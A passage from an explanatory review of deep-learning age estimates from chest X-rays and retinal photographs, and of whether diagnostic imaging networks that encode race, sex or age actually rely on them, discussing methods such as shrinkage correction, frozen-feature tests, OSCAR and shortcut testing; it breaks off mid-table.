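To correct for shrinkage, researchers fit a line that relates predicted age to actual age and measure how far each person's predicted age is from it. In the example above, the line is predicted age = 0.8 × age + 12. The line gives 44 for a 40-year-old, so a 40-year-old with a predicted age of 49 has a corrected gap of +5 years. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence*, a study of children's brains, corrects its gaps this way.

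*Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms* rescales the predicted age instead:

$$\text{corrected age}=\frac{49-12}{0.8}=46.25$$

This gives the same person a gap of +6.25. Both methods remove the average trend with age, but the second makes every gap a quarter larger, so the risk per year of gap looks smaller. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* notes that many published corrections are mathematically equivalent. Including actual age in the statistical model that relates the gap to health has much the same effect.

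Subtracting the expected gap uses the person's actual age, so it can make an inaccurate network look accurate. For example, if a network predicts 60 for everybody, the expected gap at age 40 is +20, and subtracting it gives exactly 40. The same happens at every age, so the corrected predictions have no error even though the network cannot tell ages apart. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* therefore measures accuracy only on uncorrected predictions.

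A straight-line correction is also not enough if predictions shrink toward the average age more at some ages than at others. In *Chest radiography as a biomarker of ageing* (Mitsuyama, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023), the average error was about 3 years for people up to 80 but 7.9 years for those aged 81 to 100. The root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 8.5 years in the oldest group, but it should have been nearly 10 if the errors were scattered evenly around zero. The network therefore probably misjudged almost all of these people in the same direction, presumably as too young. *Self-supervised DXA representations encode multi-system disease risk, biological aging and heritability* (2026), which uses low-dose whole-body X-ray scans, allows for this uneven shrinkage by including both age and age squared in its correction.

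### Trained on age or on death

The meaning of a gap between predicted and actual age depends on what researchers trained the network to predict. Vineet Raghu and colleagues introduced CXR-Age in *Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs* (2021). According to *CXR Age*, the team's page for the software, the researchers first trained the network to predict actual age from over 100,000 X-rays. They then adjusted it using data from participants in PLCO, an American cancer-screening trial, so that its output reflected the risk of death.

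Ieki and colleagues describe the target of this second step as a person's actual age plus the difference between the expected and actual age at death. A 60-year-old who died at 72 instead of an expected 82 would count as 70. CXR-Age is therefore a mortality risk score expressed in years. This resembles an early definition of biological age that *The AccelerAge framework* quotes, in which a 70-year-old man whose body works like a 55-year-old's has a biological age of about 55. A positive gap in CXR-Age means that an X-ray resembles those of people who died early, for whatever reason.

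Raghu's team tested CXR-Age on 40,967 other PLCO participants, whom the trial followed for up to 23 years. Each additional five years of CXR-Age went with 2.26 times the death rate, against 1.77 times for five years of actual age. These two figures, called hazard ratios, do not show that CXR-Age is the better predictor, because the two scales may be spread differently. If CXR-Age were simply actual age shrunk by a factor of 0.7, five years of CXR-Age would correspond to about seven years of actual age, and the hazard ratio would be

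$$1.77^{1/0.7}\approx 2.26$$

with no new information from the X-ray. Better evidence comes from a model that already included age, risk factors and the findings on the X-ray. Adding CXR-Age improved its predictions significantly, both in PLCO and in 5,414 people from a second trial, which enrolled heavy smokers.

Other teams trained their networks to predict only age. Ieki's team used 102,029 X-rays from the NIH, and the average error was 3.7 years on other NIH patients. Mitsuyama's team used X-rays from health check-ups of Japanese people with no recorded disease, and the average error was 3.0 years at a hospital that had supplied no training data. AgeNet was trained on 111,266 check-up X-rays of Korean adults without symptoms, according to AuntMinnie's *AI aging estimates based on chest x-rays linked to mortality* (2026).

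| Network | People tested | Comparison | Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ieki and colleagues | 1,562 patients with acute heart failure, Tokyo | Each extra year of gap | Death or return to hospital with heart failure | 1.9% |
| Ieki and colleagues | 3,586 heart patients in intensive care, Boston | Each extra year of gap | Death | 1.7% |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 34,197 patients, Osaka | Each extra year of gap | Odds of scarring or inflammation of the lungs | 8% |
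| Mitsuyama and colleagues | The same patients | Each extra year of gap | Odds of high blood pressure | 4% |
| AgeNet | 421,894 adults at check-ups, South Korea | Gap of 5 years or more | Death | 26% in men, 52% in women |

Ieki's team adjusted the heart failure result for age, sex, BMI, heart and kidney function, and two blood measurements. They adjusted the intensive care result for age, sex, kidney function, haemoglobin and two heart diagnoses. The paper prints the intensive care hazard ratio as "1017", but the margin of error, 1.003 to 1.031, shows that it should be 1.017. Mitsuyama's team adjusted for age and other chronic diseases. They looked only at diseases patients already had, so their study does not show that the gap predicts future health.

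The link between AgeNet's gap and death is more informative about ageing than CXR-Age's link, because AgeNet was not trained on deaths. CXR-Age was, so it could have learned any sign of early death, whether or not that sign was related to age. AgeNet and the networks of Ieki and Mitsuyama could learn only features that vary with age, and some of those features were also related to health.

### A perfect predictor would be useless

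If a hospital printed each patient's date of birth in the corner of the X-ray, a network could learn to read it and predict age with no error. The gap between predicted and actual age would then be zero for every patient, even those about to die, so it would carry no information about health. Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, call this the "biomarker paradox". They warn that it is a practical problem for predictors based on chemical marks on DNA, which could become almost perfect with enough data.

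The gap between predicted and actual age is useful only if it is related to health. A smaller error is therefore not a sign of a better measure of ageing, and neither is a larger error that comes from noise. Researchers still often present a smaller error as an improvement. *Accelerated retinal ageing and multimorbidity in middle-aged and older adults*, for example, argues for retinal age partly on the grounds that its average error of 3.02 years is lower than that of many other methods.

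Much of the gap does seem to be noise. When Ieki's team compared pairs of X-rays of the same patient taken within a year, the two predicted ages had a correlation of 0.967. Most of that agreement exists because both predictions follow the patient's actual age, with which they have a correlation of about 0.962. Removing the effect of age leaves a correlation between the two gaps of roughly

$$\frac{0.967-0.962^2}{1-0.962^2}\approx 0.56$$

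So a little over half of the variation in the gap persists from one X-ray to the next. The rest comes from differences between the images or from real changes in the patient during the year. The figure is approximate because the two correlations come from slightly different sets of X-rays.

Even a repeatable gap between predicted and actual age may not measure ageing. A model trained to predict age gives the most weight to the features that change most reliably with age. Sluiskes and colleagues point out that using its predictions to measure ageing assumes that these features also best show who is ageing fast. Hair greys with age, for example, but someone who goes grey early is not necessarily in worse health. Sluiskes and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test this assumption with data from a single point in time, so they need to know what happened to people later.

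Predictors trained on later deaths avoid the assumption and generally have stronger links with mortality. Chandra, Short and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning chest X-ray age, epigenetic aging clocks*, compared CXR-Age with two DNA-based predictors in 2,097 Americans. CXR-Age was associated with calcium in the heart's arteries, worse lung function and frailty. Horvath Age, the DNA predictor trained only on age, was associated with none of the measures studied. The comparison isn't neutral, since Raghu was one of the researchers and a chest X-ray has an advantage over DNA in detecting heart and lung disease.

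### The retinal age gap

In retinal photographs, the gap between predicted and actual age has a real but small link to later illness. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk*, trained a network on 11,052 UK Biobank participants without disease. Among other participants, each additional year of gap was associated with a 4% higher risk of stroke. For death from any cause, *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* cites a 2% increase in risk per year of gap, with a margin of error from 0% to 3%.

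According to *Central retinal volume derived from optical coherence tomography*, Zhu's team linked the retinal age gap to deaths from other causes but not to deaths from cardiovascular disease. This is odd because retinal networks use blood vessels, among other features, to estimate age. In a larger sample of UK Biobank participants, Trofimova's team linked the gap to later cardiovascular disease after correcting for shrinkage and adjusting for common cardiovascular risk factors. The risk of the illnesses and deaths they studied rose by 3% to 20% for each standard deviation increase in the gap.

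Some of Trofimova's results do not fit the idea that the gap measures ageing in general. Women's retinas looked about 0.3 years older than men's, although women live longer. Adjusting for height, which is related to eye size, removed about two-fifths of this difference. The network also underestimated ages by 1.9 years on average in the Dutch Rotterdam Study. Dutch volunteers may be healthier than British ones, but a different camera or age range could also explain the underestimate.

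Separate measures of "biological age" should also agree about who is ageing fast. *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis* compared a retinal network, eyeAge, with PhenoAge, an estimate from blood tests, in 64,019 UK Biobank participants. The correlation with actual age was 0.87 for eyeAge and 0.82 for PhenoAge. If the two had nothing in common except age, the correlation between them would be

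$$0.87\times 0.82\approx 0.71$$

The measured correlation was 0.72, so a person whose retina looked old for their age was hardly more likely than anyone else to have blood that looked old. Both gaps could still be related to health, since eyeAge predicted death after adjustment for age and sex. But they can't both be good measures of how fast the body as a whole ages.

### Ageing, illness or equipment

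An image can look old because the person has a disease. In Ieki's study, scarred lungs added 1.4 years to the predicted age, and fluid around the lungs added 0.8. Doctors can drain that fluid, which might lower a patient's predicted age within a day. In *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases*, a Japanese study, people with diabetes had a larger retinal age gap, and the gap grew after people developed high blood pressure. Because signs of age and disease overlap, diagnostic networks can also treat signs of age as evidence of disease, as *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found for chest X-rays.

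Trofimova's team found larger gaps between predicted and actual age in people with a history of cataract. A cloudy lens makes a retinal photograph hazier, so a network could be detecting an ageing lens instead of an ageing retina. Studies also exclude blurred photographs, which probably removes some of the people with the cloudiest lenses.

Chest X-rays also show medical devices. Pacemakers are more common in old people, so a network trained on hospital X-rays could learn to add years when it detects one. A 50-year-old with a pacemaker would then have a positive gap and a high risk of heart trouble, even if the rest of the chest looked 50. CXR-Age could have learned this from CheXpert, one of its training collections, where most images show a support device. The Munich team recorded a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator in 6.4% of its patients and a catheter in 2.0%, but does not report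 testing whether these affected the predicted age.

Bedside imaging could have a similar effect. Ieki's team used X-rays from the first two days after patients with heart failure entered hospital, when staff may have had to X-ray the sickest in bed. Hearts look wider in bedside images, so if the network associated wide hearts with old age, those patients would have larger gaps between predicted and actual age. The team adjusted for heart function, which would not fully remove this effect, but did not adjust for the X-ray view.

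However, devices and bedside images can't explain all the results. Mitsuyama's team used only standing X-rays and found that patients with several chronic diseases had larger gaps. Most acute diseases had no clear link with the gap, and patients with pneumonia had slightly smaller ones. This suggests that the network was detecting slow changes more than sudden illness. AgeNet's results come from healthy people at routine check-ups, few of whom would have had pacemakers or needed a bedside X-ray.

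The AgeNet researchers also measured how fast predicted age changed in 179,667 people who had at least three X-rays. The death rate was 51% higher in men and 71% higher in women whose predicted age rose by 1.5 years or more per calendar year than in those whose predicted age rose by 0.5 to 1.5 years. This is better evidence of change over time than a single gap between predicted and actual age, because a fixed trait such as height cannot make someone's predicted age rise quickly, though a disease that developed between the X-rays could.

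### What the gap adds to known risks

The gap between predicted and actual age can be clearly associated with death and still hardly improve a doctor's predictions. In *Explainable Biological Age from Automated Chest Radiography–based Organ Quantifications*, Chang, Park and colleagues estimated age from measurements of the lungs, heart, aorta and bones, together with clinical data. Among 257,004 Korean adults, those whose estimated age was at least half a year above their actual age had a 28% higher death rate, after adjustment for age and other factors.

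The team also reported the C-index, which is similar to the AUC and measures the share of pairs in which the person who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Among men, it was 0.769 for estimated age and 0.768 for actual age. Among women, it was 0.767 and 0.761. Using estimated age instead of actual age would therefore correctly order only about one more pair of men in every thousand.

The estimated age was also suspiciously close to actual age, with an *R*² of 0.99 in men. Five chest measurements could hardly predict age that accurately, even with clinical data. The reason may be that the team used the Klemera–Doubal method to combine its data, and one version of that method includes the person's actual age as an input. If so, the estimate could not differ much from actual age, and the small improvement is weak evidence of what an X-ray could add.

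Ieki's team found a modest improvement when they added the gap to the usual risk factors for heart failure patients. They also reported a 402-point drop in the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit for which lower is better. That drop looks too large, because a single variable with the statistical strength reported for the gap would lower the criterion by only about 5 points. The team may have fitted the two models to different numbers of patients, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

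The team also tested whether the gap merely reflected how abnormal the X-ray looked. A separate network scored each image for abnormality, and the gap still improved predictions after the team included that score. This is some evidence that the gap carries information beyond obvious disease. But the patients were all in hospital with heart failure, so most of their X-rays were probably abnormal, and a general abnormality score may not have distinguished them well.

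In Munich, CXR-Age predicted death within 30 days better than EuroSCORE II, a standard score for heart surgery. Actual age did about as well as EuroSCORE II in the surgical group and better in the catheter group. CXR-Age had higher AUCs than actual age in both the surgical group (0.87 vs. 0.79) and the catheter group (0.95 vs. 0.88), but neither difference was statistically significant, and only 12 patients died in one group and 7 in the other.

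The Munich team also reports major complications in 17.3% of patients with gaps above +10, compared with 9.2% of those with gaps between −5 and +5. This analysis combined the surgical and catheter groups, in which complications affected about 12% and 4% of patients respectively. Because of shrinkage, large positive gaps are more common in younger patients, who mostly had open surgery. The type of operation could therefore explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because 17.3% is higher than the rate in either group.

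If the gap between predicted and actual age predicts deaths in people outside the training data, after adjustment for age and known risk factors, then the image contains information about health beyond those factors, and the gap could serve as a risk score. This result would not show that the network has measured the speed of ageing, or that a treatment that lowers the gap would lengthen anyone's life.

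Doctors also can't tell from a risk score what is wrong with a patient. AuntMinnie's *CXR-Age algorithm validated in large cohort of Asian individuals* describes a 56-year-old man whose X-ray gave a CXR-Age of 68. The heat map highlighted his aorta and upper spine, but he died of lung cancer seven years later.

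## Whether diagnostic models use the demographic information they encode

Nearly all the networks described so far predicted race, sex or age. The ones that hospitals use detect disease, but a patient's race, sex or age could still influence the networks' diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues warned that if a network used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the same images.

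A diagnostic network can encode race, meaning that a second model can predict race from the network's features, without relying on it to make diagnoses. Encoding is easy to demonstrate, and some researchers have nevertheless treated it as evidence of reliance.

### Information with no weight

Suppose a network condenses each X-ray into two features, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, and scores patients for fluid around the lungs with

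$$\text{score}=2f_1+0f_2$$

If *f*<sub>2</sub> is high in women and low in men, a second model can predict sex perfectly from the features. But the weight on *f*<sub>2</sub> is zero, so changing *f*<sub>2</sub> does not change the diagnosis.

A network may not rely on sex even if it gives weight to every feature. Suppose the disease score is *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>, while *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> is positive for women and negative for men. A woman with features of 3 and 1 and a man with features of 1 and 3 both get a disease score of 4. Both tasks use both features, but the diagnosis does not depend on sex. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes, where a network can use the same features to recognise colour and shape but combine them differently.

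### Reading race from frozen features

To test whether a diagnostic model encodes race, Banerjee's team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze its weights, and replaced the final layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black, 0.84 for White and 0.80 for Asian patients. The team concluded that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

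The test cannot support that conclusion, and Glocker's team showed that it does not even establish that the network learned about race while learning to detect disease. They ran the same test on CheXpert with four networks that had different training:

| Training before the test | White (AUC) | Asian (AUC) | Black (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
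| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, yet its features predicted race as well as those of the disease networks. The new final layer must have predicted race from general-purpose visual patterns. A high AUC on this test therefore shows mainly that X-rays contain information about race, which Banerjee's team had already established.

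Glocker's team also trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone, which suggests information about race and sex adds little to diagnosis. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the disease network achieved in the frozen-feature test. Much of the available race information is therefore hard to extract from a network trained on disease alone.

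The researchers then looked for the directions in which each network's features varied most. In the disease network, the first direction separated sick from healthy patients. Race and sex showed no obvious pattern, but younger patients were grouped near those without disease. In the network trained on all three tasks, the first direction mainly separated the sexes, the second separated sick from healthy patients, and the third and fourth reflected race. These directions are perpendicular, so changing a patient's features along the race direction need not change the disease score. But the team warns that inspecting plots can miss weak associations, and statistical tests found that scores for fluid around the lungs were shifted in Black patients.

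Encoding may matter more in foundation models, which are large networks whose features researchers reuse for many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared such a model with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that it encoded demographic information beyond human levels. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined another model, trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They balanced the test images by race, age and disease, then compared men with women and each racial group with the others along the three directions in the model's features that mainly reflected disease. They found significant differences in ten of the twelve comparisons, compared with four for an ordinary network trained on CheXpert.

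This is closer to evidence of reliance, because it concerns the directions that matter most for diagnosis. Diagnostic models built on the foundation model also performed unevenly. Their true positive rate minus their false positive rate was about 11% below the average across groups for detecting fluid in Black patients, and about 7% below average for identifying women's X-rays that showed no disease. The ordinary network had smaller disparities, but it also performed better overall. The two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that stronger encoding caused the disparities.

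### Who gets missed

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the harm directly in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with an abnormality whom a network labels as having "no finding". These patients might wait longer for treatment if a hospital used the network to decide whom doctors see first.

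They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, an NIH collection and all three together, a total of 707,626 images. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one with race and insurance labels, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although few patients were that old.

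The networks generally made fewer false reports of disease in the same groups. Seyyed-Kalantari's team argued that this pattern is consistent only with selective underdiagnosis, because noise would increase both kinds of error.

But selective underdiagnosis can occur even when a network doesn't rely on race. Suppose a network misses 30% of patients with small lesions and 5% of patients with large amounts of fluid. If lesions account for 60% of the illness in one group and 30% in another, and fluid accounts for the rest, the network misses 20% of the sick patients in the first group and 12.5% in the second without using group membership. Something like this may have happened in the study, since the patients whom the networks missed were more likely than other sick patients to have lung lesions and less likely to have fluid.

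Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the design of Seyyed-Kalantari's study could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. Groups can differ in characteristics such as age, in how common disease is, and in how accurate their labels are. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had randomly split each dataset into training and test images, so both parts had the same flaws. If doctors often overlooked disease in one group, for example, the labels would record those patients as healthy. A network that repeated the doctors' mistakes would then appear accurate, so flawed data can hide unfairness as well as exaggerate it.

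Glocker and colleagues tested how much the make-up of the test data affected the results. They set each network's threshold so that it wrongly labelled 20% of all sick patients as having no finding. Among Black patients, the rate was 25% in MIMIC-CXR and 23% in CheXpert. When the team resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the rate came close to 20% for every group. The original gaps also stayed much the same when the team tested each network on the other dataset, which suggests that the gaps came from the test patients. But both datasets come from American university hospitals, so both networks may have learned the same bias.

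Even after resampling, the networks were still worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. A gap that disappears after resampling still affects patients, because a hospital cannot resample the people it treats.

### One threshold for everyone

Seyyed-Kalantari's team found that the two error rates changed in opposite directions, and a shift in one group's scores can produce this pattern. Suppose the scores of patients without a disease follow a bell curve, and the scores of patients with it follow an equally wide curve 1.5 standard deviations higher. The AUC is 0.86, and a threshold that catches 80% of the sick patients raises a false alarm for 26% of the others. In a second group, every score is 0.35 standard deviations higher. The network still separates sick from healthy patients equally well, so the AUC remains 0.86, but the same threshold catches 88% of the sick patients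 and raises a false alarm for 38% of the others.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found that racial differences usually follow this pattern. They built 117 models to detect 13 findings, using the frozen features of nine public networks, and gave each model a single threshold. For each model, they measured the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. Chance alone would produce some gap, so they resampled patients to estimate how large it would be.

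| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms, per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Difference expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the fewest false alarms in 89 of the models and the lowest detection rate in 61. Among patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. This fits the earlier report of underdiagnosis, but the cause may be where the threshold is set rather than how well the models recognise disease.

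The zeros in the table are not conclusive, because the study could have missed real differences in AUC of several hundredths. In MIMIC-CXR, a racial difference in AUC typically had to reach 0.082 to be significant, and the median difference was 0.060. AUC did differ significantly between age groups in 64 of the models, so adjusting the threshold would not solve that problem.

Lotfinia's team also showed that repeated images of the same patient can make groups appear to differ when they don't. They shuffled the race labels among patients, which removes any true difference between the groups. When they treated each image as independent, about half of their tests for false alarms still found a significant difference. When they resampled whole patients, only 5% did. After adjusting for repeated images, 16 of 21 differences from earlier chest X-ray studies remained significant.

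Age and X-ray view do not fully explain the shifts in scores. When the team compared patients within the same hospital, view and age band, the racial difference in false alarms was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. The way the networks were trained does not seem to explain the shifts either. The typical difference was about 9 false alarms per 100 images for the public networks, 10 for networks trained on racially balanced data and 9 for a network with random weights. But Glocker's test showed that random features also encode race, so the final layer could still be using it. Differences in disease severity or label accuracy could also shift the scores.

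A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari's team had already listed several problems with this. Small groups have too little data to set an accurate threshold, combining race, sex and age multiplies the number of thresholds, and people do not always report their race the same way.

### Do stronger encoders treat groups less equally?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, connected encoding to unequal errors by comparing 3,456 models they trained on MIMIC-CXR. They varied the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and the settings. For each model, they measured encoding with a frozen-feature test and calculated a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. The gap reached 30 percentage points between patients aged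 18–40 and those aged 80–100.

| Diagnosis | Groups compared | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang's team acknowledges that a model may encode an attribute without using it, but they write in their abstract that they "confirm" that medical AI uses demographic shortcuts. Trafton is more cautious in the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, writing that the models "may be using" such shortcuts.

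The correlations are strong, but they don't show that encoding causes the fairness gap. Their *p*-values imply that each rests on only about 24 to 34 data points, far fewer than 3,456 models. More importantly, a change in training can affect encoding and fairness separately. For example, hearts tend to change with age, so a network that picks up subtle changes in the heart will encode age more strongly. It may also give older patients higher disease scores and so miss fewer of them than of younger patients. Encoding and the fairness gap would then rise together even if the network never used age as a cue for disease. To show that encoding causes the gap, researchers would have to change the encoding while leaving the rest of the training alone, which a method called shortcut testing attempts.

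A fairness gap can arise even when a model's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. When disease is more common in one group, a model generally cannot be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates. Yang's team found this conflict for the "no finding" label, where models with smaller fairness gaps between age groups had larger differences in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85.

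The study's results from other hospitals are useful whatever the cause of the gaps. A model's accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes a model trained at Stanford that underdiagnosed men and women equally there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

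Models that encoded demographics less strongly were often the fairest at new hospitals. Measuring this encoding may therefore help developers choose a model, even if the encoding does not cause the unfairness. Encoding demographics is not unfair in itself, and *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that it can sometimes be beneficial if it stops a model from inheriting biases in how people define disease.

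### Comparing where two networks look

If a diagnostic network relies on sex, it should give weight to the same parts of an image as a network that predicts sex. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, turned this idea into a method called OSCAR:

1. Train a baseline network to detect the disease, using data in which disease and sex are unrelated. Train a second network on the same images to predict sex.
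2. Make a heat map of every test image for the baseline network, the sex network and the diagnostic network under suspicion.
3. Divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance in each map, and take the median rank of each region for each network.
4. Remove the part of the suspect network's ranking that the baseline ranking predicts, do the same for the sex network, and correlate what is left.

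Step 4 matters because a disease and a person's sex can both affect the same part of the chest. A high correlation means the suspect network resembles the sex network in ways that an ordinary diagnostic network does not.

To test the method, the team built a CheXpert training set that strongly encouraged a shortcut. Of the 5,000 images with fluid around the lungs, 4,975 showed women, and of the 5,000 without fluid, 4,975 showed men. A ResNet50 network trained on these images had a correlation of about 0.9 with the sex network. As the team added more men with fluid and women without it, the correlation fell towards zero and accuracy improved for the group with the worst results.

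Encoding barely changed, with an AUC for reading sex from the features of 0.92 after training on the skewed data and 0.91 after training on balanced data. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration that encoding and reliance differ, because one network had a strong incentive to use sex and the other had almost none. In a second network design, though, the gap was larger, with an AUC of 0.88 for the skewed data and 0.76 for the balanced data.

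OSCAR has been tested only on an easy case so far. Hospital data are unlikely to be as skewed as that training set, and the team studied only sex, not race. Heat maps show only location, so they could miss a difference between two networks that respond to different properties of the same region. OSCAR also needs enough images from every combination of sex and disease to train the baseline network.

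### Taking the information away

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much diagnosis relies on patient characteristics in ordinary data. They used 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and six networks that had not trained on them. For each characteristic, they subtracted from every feature the part that a straight-line formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained the diagnostic layer and recorded how far its AUC fell, averaged over ten findings.

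| Characteristic removed | AUC for reading it from the features | Fall in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these to read from the features and mattered least. Removing age, which is both strongly encoded and linked to many of the findings, lowered the AUC by 0.012. Across 24 characteristics, how strongly a characteristic was statistically linked to a finding explained about half the variation in how much removing it lowered the AUC. How strongly it was encoded explained almost none of the rest. This makes sense, because putting weight on a characteristic that doesn't help to predict the finding doesn't lower the diagnostic layer's training loss.

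The 0.0015 drop in AUC for race is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a model could use race in a way that matters to patients and still show a drop that small. In the earlier example of two groups with shifted scores, suppose the higher-scoring group makes up a fifth of the patients, and 26% of that group has the disease, compared with 18% of the other group. Removing the shift would lower the AUC for all patients together by only about 0.002, but would prevent 12 false alarms per 100 healthy patients in the higher-scoring group.

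The removal was also incomplete. A more flexible model could still predict sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Achara's team found a similar reason for caution in their deliberately skewed networks. Removing the direction that encoded the sensitive attribute did not affect how well those networks classified images, even though their training had strongly encouraged the use of that attribute.

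Kim's team also found that removing race left the gap in AUC between racial groups almost unchanged (0.070 instead of 0.071). They take this as evidence that the gap does not come from simple use of race. But much of the gap could be due to chance. Lotfinia's team estimated that, in the same hospital's data, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046 between the best and worst of four racial groups.

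Removing demographic information changed error rates more clearly in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), which used CheXpert and removed sex, race and age together from the features of two foundation models. In BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 had been 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group, and the gap shrank to 5.4 points. In RAD-DINO, it shrank from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. This suggests that the models had been using age, or signs of disease that go with age. The gap between Black and White patients also shrank, from 9.5 to 4.4 points in BiomedCLIP and from 10.6 to 9.6 in RAD-DINO, but the change in BiomedCLIP could be due to chance.

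Askari and Golnari were mainly interested in privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone with a patient's record tries to infer from a model's outputs whether the record was in its training data. If strongly encoding a patient's race, sex or age made the patient easier to identify in this way, removing that information would protect privacy as well as fairness. To test this, they trained 200 small diagnostic models for each set-up, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each patient's scores from models trained on that patient's data with scores from models trained without it.

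How strongly the features encoded a patient's demographics was essentially unrelated to how exposed that patient was to the attack. All 72 associations tested in CheXpert were close to zero, and removing the demographic information did not reduce the leakage. The model's design and length of training mattered much more. With RAD-DINO features, the attack had an AUC of 0.69 against a simple one-layer model and 0.91 against a larger model trained for 30 rounds, although the two models diagnosed disease about equally well. Stopping the larger model's training after five rounds lowered the attack's AUC to 0.69.

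## Telling a demographic shortcut from shared biology

When researchers remove information about age or sex from a network's features, its diagnoses usually get a little worse. The network may have been using age or sex as a clue to the diagnosis. Or the disease may change the image in much the same way as ageing does, so removing information about age also removes some information about the disease.

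Glaucoma, a group of diseases that damage the optic nerve, shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. It is far more common in old age. *The incidence rates and prevalence of treated glaucoma in the United Kingdom* (Velez-Nandayapa, Eggenschwiler and colleagues, 2026) reports treated glaucoma in 0.3% of adults under 60 and 9.4% of people over 80. As nerve fibres die, the cup, a pale hollow in the middle of the optic disc, gets wider. Normal ageing has a similar but milder effect. *Normative profile of retinal nerve fiber layer thickness* (Al Asmi, Azeem and colleagues, 2026), a study of 378 healthy Omani adults, found an average cup-to-disc ratio of 0.44 in people under 30 and 0.52 in people aged 40 or over. The layer of nerve fibres around the disc was about 5% thinner in the older group.

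A network would be using a shortcut if it gave old-looking eyes high glaucoma scores because most of the glaucoma patients in its training data were old. If it instead measured the optic cup, which changes with both age and glaucoma, it would be using biology that the two share. Removing age from the features would lower its accuracy in either case.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

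Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called ShorT in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. It varies how strongly a network encodes age and tracks whether the network's errors become more or less even across ages. They trained networks on NIH chest X-rays with two final layers, one to detect fluid around the lungs and one to predict age. During training, both layers adjust the weights they share. The team multiplied the age layer's adjustments by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and a negative one weakens that encoding. They trained five networks for each of 25 factors, which gave them 125 to compare.

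To measure unfairness, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+s\times\text{age}$$

once to patients with fluid, where *p* is the chance that the network detects it, and once to patients without fluid, where *p* is the chance of a false alarm. The unfairness score is the average size of the two slopes *s*, so zero means that neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age.

The team also removed some patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and fluid.

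| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
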